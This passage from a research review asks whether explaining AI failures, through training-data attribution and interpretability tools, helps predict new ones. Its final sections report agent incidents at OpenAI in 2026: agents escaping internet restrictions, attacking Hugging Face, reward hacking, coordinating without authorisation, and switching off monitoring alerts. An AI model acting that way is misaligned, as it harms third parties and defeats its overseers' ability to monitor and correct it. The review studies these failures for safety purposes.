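| Swap the labels of 30,000 pairs | 1.66% | 3.73% | 4.96% |
| Remove all pairs from four source models | 1.17% | 3.03% | Not tested |

The three larger changes reduced harmful answers by 63, 78 and 85 per cent when activations guided the choice. The last row covers the 20 language models that had written the answers. Four of them contributed far more than their share of the worst pairs. The 1.17 per cent in that row comes from a variant of the ranking method; the standard version gave 2.33 per cent.

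Swapping labels at random (the random column) cut harmful answers by 35 per cent, so not all of the 78 per cent reduction came from finding the right pairs. Swapping also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5 to about 68 per cent. When the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, they got better results by having the language model read the pairs and choose than by using activations.

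The repairs are impressive, but discovering the faults is more relevant to foreseeing surprises. A developer who traces a known fault, as OpenAI did with the goblins, has already been surprised. Xiao and Aranguri did not tell their method which fault to look for, so a developer could use it to find one before release, even if nobody had thought to test for it. SURF falls in between, since someone has to name the type of failure but not its trigger.

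The method detects unwanted habits rather than predicting them, because it compares answers from a model that has already finished training. But the vectors for the training pairs require only the earlier model, so a developer could group those vectors before training and treat each group as a prediction about what the model will learn. The experiments on OLMo 2 don't show how well this would work.

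People also have to look at the groups and recognise a problem, which was easy here because harmful compliance is a familiar danger. A rare fault may not appear in a sample of a few hundred prompts.

### When the model writes its own training data

All these searches need a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, however, the model writes new answers, called rollouts, throughout training, and each one can change what it writes next. A developer can inspect the tasks and the reward before training, but not the rollouts, which don't exist yet. Attribution research has mostly dealt with fixed datasets, including the passages with reversed facts that Grosse and colleagues tested and the villainous web pages that Vetter and colleagues ranked.

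In October 2026, Nautiyal, an independent researcher, tested whether attribution works in this setting by using a habit with a known cause (*Which Rollout Taught It That?*). Nautiyal first used a few examples to teach a small model with 1.5 billion weights to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then gave a bonus to some of the rollouts containing "QZXBT" early in reinforcement learning. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rewarded rollouts and retraining had weakened the habit, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect. An attribution method that works should therefore pick out the rewarded rollouts.

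The methods tested compare gradients, the directions in which each piece of training pushes the weights. At first they seemed to succeed, identifying the guilty rollouts at more than four times the rate expected by chance. But ranking the steps of training by the size of their gradients, with no reference to the habit, did about as well. The reason lies in how this kind of training turns rewards into updates. The model writes a group of four answers to each prompt, and the update depends on

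$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the group's average reward and standard deviation. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 give the same four values of $A$ as 0, 0, 0 and 8. If all four rewards are equal, the group teaches nothing. The planted bonus made rewards differ within groups that would otherwise have been uniform, so it produced large gradients whatever it rewarded. The methods had mostly found the steps in which the model learned something. Among those steps, they did no better than chance.

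Nautiyal then scored individual rollouts, adjusting for the text's fluency, because fluency alone predicted which answers contained the habit at least as well as the gradients did. In the last two columns below, guessing would score 0.5.

| Training run | Trigger questions answered with "QZXBT" | Score using gradient direction | Score using gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 0.486 | 0.726 |
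| Second | 40% | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| Third | 70% | 0.629 | 0.737 |

The runs differed only in their random numbers, yet their results conflict on which method works. Even a new set of answers from the second model lowered its direction score from 0.624 to 0.526, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. The first column shows that the same tasks and reward produced habits of very different strength, which makes forecasting just as difficult.

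The gradient for the word "QZXBT" alone, measured where it occurred in real answers, was more consistent and pointed towards the habit in all three runs. Over a whole answer, the gradients for the other words obscure this signal. The experiment used one small model, one training method and one artificial word, so larger models may behave differently.

OpenAI didn't need gradients to trace its models' habit of mentioning goblins, because it could search for the word and compare rewards. Nautiyal concedes that a text search would nearly solve the artificial case too. Attribution would be far more useful for habits such as sycophancy, which have no telltale word, but their causes may also be the hardest to isolate. Nautiyal cites a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues in which the source of sycophancy was spread so thinly through a preference dataset that filtering it out meant discarding much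 of the data.

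## Do tools that read a model's internals improve predictions?

Two controlled tests give mixed evidence on whether reading a model's internals helps people predict its behaviour. In 2025, one group found that a known internal mechanism helped predict a model's mistakes. In 2026, another group found that tools for reading activations did not help predict unexpected behaviour. Reading the training data has sometimes worked better than measuring activations for finding harmful examples, but that doesn't show whether reading the internals helps with prediction.

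### A coding error and its cause

The later test is in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), for which Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built a system called CHIVE to find odd behaviour in a model and run experiments to explain it. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which uses similar tools to assess its own models.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, the first value and then adds the second. With the values 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma claimed that it returned 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. The likely culprits were the names "max" and "min", which suggest the limits of a range. CHIVE tested this by editing the prompt:

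| Change to the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Call the parameters "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Call them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Call them "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |

The first four rows support the explanation, and the fifth rules out the surrounding script as the cause. A counterfactual prediction about this case would mean predicting, from the original conversation alone, whether renaming the parameters "a" and "b" would make a difference.

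CHIVE produces thousands of such cases in four steps:

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags behaviour that seems unexpected and occurs in at least 30 per cent of them.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new answers after each edit and measures how much the behaviour changes.
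4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep only cases with high scores.

Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the resulting explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete. They test predictors only on the measured effects of the edits, which don't depend on what anyone believes about the cause.

### What the tools added to the transcript

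The main test used 1,294 claims about Gemma, each saying that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. For the true claims, the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and for the false ones by at most 15. The false claims were plausible because the agent had thought those edits worth trying.

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and estimated the probability that a claim was true. In other trials it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

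- An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activations at a chosen token.
- An SAE lists the most active features at a chosen token, along with their labels.

The predictor could read the activations but not change them, since steering the model would come close to running the experiment. The table gives the AUROC scores, where guessing would score 0.5:

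| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini's clearly worse. The tools still didn't help when the researchers gave Opus either more or less tool output, or when they had Claude Fable 5 spend a night looking for better ways to use the tools. They also didn't help when the researchers repeated the test on a second model, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning.

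The tools did change some of the predictors' answers. The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's answer on 16 per cent of the true claims and 10 per cent of the false ones, mostly to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones.

The autoencoder helped in one case, where Gemma had misread an expression in computer-generated code. Opus attributed the mistake to the surrounding code, but the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Gemma had memorised a wrong explanation of the expression itself. Opus then correctly predicted that the mistake would persist when Gemma saw the expression alone. In another case, the descriptions misled Opus. Gemma had to look up a channel on the streaming site Twitch and filled in the name "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an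 unrelated tool. Because xqc is also a famous streamer, the autoencoder produced descriptions of famous streamers, and Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker hints of a causal link appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. Adding these hints to the transcript-only forecast raised its AUROC by only 0.001, so the transcript already contained nearly all the useful information in them.

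Some researchers argue that such tools are more useful for suggesting explanations than for choosing between them. To examine this, Karvonen and colleagues took the four published cases in which the autoencoder's developers used it to find the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, the causes seem to have been fairly easy to think of without looking inside a model.

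These results help explain why the tools seemed so useful in exercises like the one Amodei described, where teams searched for a planted flaw. Narrow fine-tuning often leaves a model with active concepts unrelated to the prompt, and a tool can find the flaw by listing them. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out in such a list.

### Training models to predict themselves

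The same experiments were also useful as training data. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on about 37,000 and 40,000 claims about their own behaviour, respectively, then tested them on cases left out of training. Both models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, including on a type of simulated conversation not used in training.

They also improved on a different task. The researchers added a hint to a question, such as a user's opinion or a professor's supposed answer, and asked the model whether it would have answered differently without the hint. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes nearly every time. After training, when the hint was a user's opinion, it answered yes in 82 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer and 9 per cent of the cases where it hadn't.

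This isn't good evidence that the models learned to look inside themselves. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did, and Qwen likewise matched Llama at predicting Llama. By contrast, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) had reported that Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of itself on a different task, predicting how changes to a model's activations would affect its output. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ, and suggest that a model may need more training on such varied behaviour before any inside knowledge improves its predictions.

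Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words was less successful. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but made strong models' predictions worse, because the explanations included specific, confident claims that were often wrong. Predicting behaviour and explaining it were therefore partly separate skills, and training improved the first more reliably.

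A follow-up, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), applies CHIVE's method to a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. It trains an observer to predict how often a behaviour will occur after an edit, which is harder than giving a yes-or-no answer. The follow-up extends the training experiment but doesn't repeat the comparison between tools and transcripts. Nobody outside the original team appears to have published a repeat of that comparison.

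### Predicting errors from a known mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran the earlier and more encouraging test in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly when a prompt changed in a way that shouldn't matter, such as a switch to another currency.

They used five tasks. In one, the model reads text such as "Carl and Dina were working at the library. Dina decided to give a book to" and has to name the person mentioned only once. The other four were judging whether a price falls within a range, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions, and following an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books.

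For each task, earlier research had proposed at least part of the mechanism. In the naming task, the model first works out whether the unrepeated name came first or second, then copies the name in that position. Huang and colleagues located this intermediate result by transplanting activations between prompts:

$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^{\top}Q)\,r_{\text{base}} + Q^{\top}Q\,r_{\text{source}}$$

Here $r_{\text{base}}$ and $r_{\text{source}}$ are the activations at the same place in the network for two prompts, and the rows of $Q$ are the directions thought to hold the intermediate result. The first term keeps everything about the base prompt except that result, and the second adds the result from the source prompt. If $Q$ is right, inserting "second" into the prompt about Carl and Dina should change the answer from Carl to Dina. The researchers searched for the $Q$ that produced such changes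 most reliably.

They then turned the mechanism into a forecast in two ways. In counterfactual simulation, they transplant the intermediate result from a new prompt into $k$ prompts that the model has already answered correctly, and count how often the answer changes as the mechanism implies:

$$f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[\text{answer}_i = \text{expected answer}_i]$$

If nine out of ten transplants produce the expected name, the new prompt scores 0.9, and the model probably solved it in the usual way. A low score suggests that the usual mechanism failed, so the answer is more likely to be wrong.

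The other method, value probing, takes less compute. The researchers train a simple classifier to recognise "first" and "second" from the activations along the same directions. They treat low classifier confidence on a new prompt as a sign that the model will get it wrong.

They compared these methods with the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it gave its answer, and with classifiers trained to tell right answers from wrong ones without any knowledge of the mechanism. The table gives AUROC scores for one altered version of each task:

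| Task and change | Model's confidence (best version) | Classifier on the prompt's last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepeated name, with names in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Price range, with a different currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| City's country, with all the examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, with a misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
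| Harry Potter, with longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered versions tested, and improved the average AUROC by almost 14 per cent over the earlier methods. Value probing was less reliable, and scored only 0.603 even on the original version of the city task.

The price task is the most informative. With the original prompts, the ordinary classifier scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation 0.907. Changing the currency sign reduced the classifier's score to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.856. The classifier had learned a pattern that went with correct answers under familiar conditions but stopped working when they changed. Defenders of internal explanation expect knowing the mechanism to help most when conditions change in this way.

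The benefit depended on how much researchers already knew. The multiple-choice questions covered subjects from law to algebra, but the known mechanism explained only how the model selects an option. On the original questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 achieved by using the model's own confidence.

### Why the two tests disagree

The tests differ in several ways, any of which could have affected the result:

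| | Karvonen and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Known beforehand | The transcript and a proposed edit | A mechanism that researchers had tested by intervening on it |
| Predicted | Whether an edit would change an odd behaviour | Whether an answer was correct |
| Use of internals | Reading only | Reading and transplanting |
| Had the model already processed the new prompt? | No | Yes |
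| Rival predictor | A frontier language model reading the transcript | The model's confidence and other readings of its activations |

A test of whether internal readings add anything to text depends most on which predictor they are compared with. Huang and colleagues didn't compare their methods with a capable language model that read the question and Llama's answer. Such a model would probably have done extremely well on several tasks, because it could find the unrepeated name or compare the prices itself. The study shows that a causally tested mechanism predicts better than other internal signals, but not whether it predicts better than a model that reads the text.

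Karvonen and colleagues used a much stronger baseline, but they didn't give the predictor a tested mechanism, so it had to work out the cause of each behaviour from scattered descriptions of activations. A tested mechanism for the error with "max" and "min" might have helped, but someone would first have to find it, and then find one for each of hundreds of other behaviours. The researchers also acknowledge that activations alone may not contain the causal relationship, in which case a tool would have to examine the model's weights.

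Both studies concern predictions about new inputs to a model that researchers are already examining, the easiest of the four grades of prediction. Huang and colleagues' methods barely qualify, because they have to run the model on the new prompt before estimating whether its answer is right. A developer could use them to flag doubtful answers as they appear, but not to list in advance the prompts that will cause them. The predictors in the CHIVE test did have to forecast behaviour on prompts they had no answers for, and did so fairly well by reading. Neither study tested whether an explanation still worked on a new model, or predicted a new kind of failure.

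Even a mechanism that passes causal tests may predict poorly. Huang and colleagues found that internal variables that controlled the model's answers more reliably usually predicted correctness better, until control was nearly perfect. Some activations in earlier layers controlled the answer strongly but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly.

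Li and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in their networks for judging parentheses, where some attention heads that predicted a rule interfered with it. They also trained 79 small language models to turn English statements into questions. Certain attention patterns again predicted which rule a model would apply to unfamiliar sentences, but disabling them didn't change its behaviour on those sentences. In the parentheses networks, attention patterns improved on predictions made from the training settings alone, which is a point in favour of reading internals. However, the networks were tiny, and the comparison didn't include predictions by a capable reader.

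### Behaviour that experiments can't easily check

Anyone who can run Gemma can rename the parameters and see what happens, so nobody needs a tool to predict the result. A commenter on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the CHIVE study, argues that the tools are more useful where such experiments are hard to run. The commenter appears to be Samuel Marks, who supervised the research.

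Marks's main example is a model that avoids harming someone because it has recognised that it is in a test, but never writes this down. Researchers could in principle make the scenario more realistic and see whether the model behaves worse, but it is very hard to build a convincing test in which a model has the chance to kill someone. Another example is an answer with flaws too subtle for people to notice, but which the model might represent as flawed. Marks considers the CHIVE test fair, and it made him less confident in the tools, but he had never expected them to be most useful there.

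This is a reasonable defence, and the CHIVE results can't refute it, but they do make it harder to trust the tools in such cases, where a wrong reading could easily go unnoticed. In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues discuss a recent report's claim that one of the company's models bypassed permissions and viewed this as legitimate. The claim is reassuring only if the model would have left the permissions alone had it thought otherwise, and nobody had tested that counterfactual prediction. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools should count only as "suggestive evidence". Because most case studies in such reports lack a comparison with someone who has read only the transcript, they also suggest that future case studies distinguish what the tools revealed from what the transcript already showed.

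## Has explaining surprises reduced their number?

Checking whether surprises have become rarer would require a consistent count over several years, and nobody independent of the developers seems to keep one. The best available test is a series of incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. The agents repeatedly did things OpenAI had not expected, and the company published explanations between some of the incidents.

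### Why a count can mislead

The number of surprises people hear about depends on more than how often models misbehave. Suppose agents work for $U$ hours and do something unexpected $\lambda$ times an hour. If people notice a share $d$ of these events and make public a share $r$ of the ones they notice, the expected public count is

$$R = U \lambda d r$$

In this invented example, the count triples although agents have become half as likely to surprise anyone in a given hour:

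| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of agent work | 1 million | 3 million |
| Surprises per million hours | 100 | 50 |
| Share noticed | 20% | 40% |
| Share of those made public | 50% | 50% |
| Public count | 10 | 30 |

OpenAI intensified its search for incidents during 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had been reviewing its agents' activity since July and had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company disclosed four further incidents on 16 October. It rated two of them critical, but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. A count by announcement date would therefore place these incidents in October instead of the months when they occurred.

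Companies may make only a small share of surprises public. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and had disclosed only 27 of those cases, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). If so, OpenAI left about two thirds of the cases undisclosed. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

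It is also unclear what to count. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. That could count as one incident, 700 agents or, by the complaint's figures, 17,600 actions. Some events don't fit the existing categories. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had filled. The European code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident was not clearly either. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, OpenAI said the field lacked standards for reporting such incidents. In September it published a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.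 The framework is useful, but the company still decides what to report.

Surprises can also become more severe as their number falls. A year with 20 new verbal tics has more surprises than a year with one attack on another company, but few people would prefer the second year.

A series that could settle the question would need:

- a fixed definition of a surprise, applied by people who don't work for the developer
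- the date each event happened, as well as the date someone disclosed it
- the amount of use in each period
- the same search effort for every model, such as a fixed number of hours of testing
- separate records of how serious each event was and whether anyone had already described that kind of failure
- a record of what researchers expected beforehand

Betley's team made the last kind of record for emergent misalignment, but nobody seems to have made one for the Hugging Face attack. One of its investigators called it "an absolutely wild incident" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, which is good evidence of surprise but was written after the attack. Tang and colleagues' tests of glitch tokens apply the same measure to models from different years and show no sign of decline, but they count a failure that people already knew about.

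### The July explanation and the Hugging Face attack

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI let some of its staff use a model built to work by itself for very long periods. The model did things that the company's tests had not captured, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) attributes this to its persistence. Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, staff told it to post its results only to an internal chat service, but it also published them on a public website, as the benchmark's instructions required.

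OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of single actions. OpenAI reported that better results on the new tests had led to safer behaviour in real use, and that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since restoring access.

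The post appeared on 20 July, the same day OpenAI established that its agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face earlier that month. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents taking a cybersecurity test reached the internet, which OpenAI had meant to prevent, broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated on OpenAI's premises. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

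This was partly the kind of failure that OpenAI had just explained. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Someone who had read the July post before the attack could have expected an agent stuck on such a task to exceed its limits. But the post was about models working alone and gave no reason to expect hundreds of agents to organise themselves.

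Publication came too late to prevent the attack, although OpenAI must have understood the persistence problem weeks earlier, when it restored access to the first model. It didn't apply that lesson to the cybersecurity test, where the monitors it used to read models' reasoning were not running. OpenAI estimates that the version of the monitors in use by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

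Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several other warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and gaining internet access it should not have had, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July didn't realise how significant this was. Their engineers repaired the affected service, and on 8 July, the day they finished rebuilding it, agents got back onto the internet. As with the Comet's first modifications, people made repairs without having found the cause, so neither case is evidence that correct explanations don't help.

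### What OpenAI blamed in August

On 26 August OpenAI published a much fuller explanation, identifying four patterns in the agents' behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and adopting one another's goals. One agent, for instance, hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent messaged it "GO". OpenAI also blamed missing safeguards and its own slow response to early signs.

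Reward hacking was the most familiar of these. OpenAI points to a decade-old example in which an agent playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course. Researchers had understood for years why a system trained to score well might cheat, so some kind of cheating was easy to foresee. But nobody appears to have used that general explanation to forecast an attack on another company.

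The agents' motive matters for choosing a repair. Most of them already had the answers to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked, because the agents believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI agrees that many agents reasoned this way, but adds that they were wrong, since its version of the program made no such check. A developer who thought the agents wanted the answers could have hidden the answers better and still had the same attack.

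The causes in training are less certain. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. It says that rewarding the cheating "may have contributed", and believes the communication grew out of training on tasks where agents are supposed to cooperate. Both ideas are plausible, but OpenAI found the trends by rechecking old records with monitors it had improved using lessons from the investigation. It doesn't report retraining the model without the suspected causes, as Murray and colleagues did with Tülu 3.

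The outside investigators also did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's planned remedies, which were beyond the scope of their work. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations of whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether a developer's countermeasures would reliably address the root causes.

### What happened after the explanation

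The August explanation was tested within a month. On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot despite OpenAI's restrictions on internet access, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). As in May and July, an agent had got onto the internet from a place where OpenAI meant to prevent it. OpenAI attributed the access to a configuration error, which explains how the agent could get out but not why it tried.

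The consequences were much smaller this time. OpenAI says it contained the incident, and nobody has reported damage comparable to that at Hugging Face. An optimist can fairly call that progress, since the agents had first reached the internet in May and OpenAI didn't grasp the extent of the problem until July.

OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again as other issues emerge. The pause came just after OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. In one case, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission's site and posted it elsewhere. OpenAI had also described the problem of going beyond the task in August, but these events happened in the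 summer, so they provide little evidence about whether the explanation helped.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. They succeeded, and also found ways to communicate that OpenAI had not intended. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the exercise "found weaknesses that required repairs". OpenAI repaired them and resumed training on 1 October. The exercise was a search for further cases of a known failure, and it worked in that OpenAI found the weaknesses before another incident exposed them. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported more weaknesses, from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents prevent the monitoring of hundreds of their actions. OpenAI says it has repaired all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood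 have not verified this.

The earlier explanations fit one behaviour in the October disclosures less well. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that agents working on two internal coding tasks weakened a system meant to flag misbehaviour and switched off its alerts. OpenAI said it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation" and was assessing whether its models had a wider tendency to avoid monitoring.

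Whether this is a new kind of failure depends on how strictly one defines "new". The July post had already described a model deliberately getting past an automated check. Wijk and colleagues had found that at least 20 per cent of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, though in the cases they saw, the aim was always to fool the scoring program, not people. A careful reader could have suspected that models would target the monitors next. But OpenAI's August remedies relied heavily on monitoring, and none of the four patterns the company identified was an attempt to disable that monitoring.

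### Repairing failures and preventing new ones

Optimists have good evidence that developers can reduce a failure once they have identified it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study, AI systems acting as researchers mitigated all ten failures they targeted. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during the cybersecurity test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Some improvements also seem to carry over to later models. If Bubeck is right, models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the failures that Apple's researchers reported in 2025.

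In each case, someone had chosen which failure to repair before the work began. If automated researchers can make such repairs with few resources, known failures may last for days instead of months, which would be a large practical gain. In the earlier equation for successive models, this would raise the share of defects that developers repair, but it wouldn't by itself reduce the number that each new model adds.

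OpenAI's remedies for the agents include repairs, such as closing particular security flaws, and changes to training that could prevent failures in later models, much as rounded windows did in later aircraft. OpenAI is rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is impossible, and is building training tasks to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. These changes follow directly from the August explanation, but they target the behaviours it identified, and OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents "may not resemble this one".

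Isolating agents from the internet could protect better against unfamiliar failures, because an agent that can't get online can't attack another company, whatever would lead it to try. This protection doesn't depend on understanding the model, so it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for defences outside the model more than the idea that explaining past surprises helps predict new ones.

OpenAI seems to have fixed problems after they occurred more than it prevented new ones. Agents gained internet access they should not have had in May, July and September, and in tests before training resumed. If OpenAI had found a shared cause in August and removed everything that followed from it, the September incident should not have happened. Meanwhile, agents behaved in other ways that OpenAI's published explanations had not covered, first by forming organised groups and later by interfering with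 monitoring.

This is weak evidence, though. It comes from a few incidents at one company, which mostly decided what to disclose, and the models and the amount of work they did changed throughout. The September incident came only 25 days after the August explanation, and changes to training take longer than that to reach a finished model, as the goblins in GPT-5.5 showed. A fairer test will be how models trained with the August changes behave, provided someone searches them as thoroughly as OpenAI searched their predecessors.
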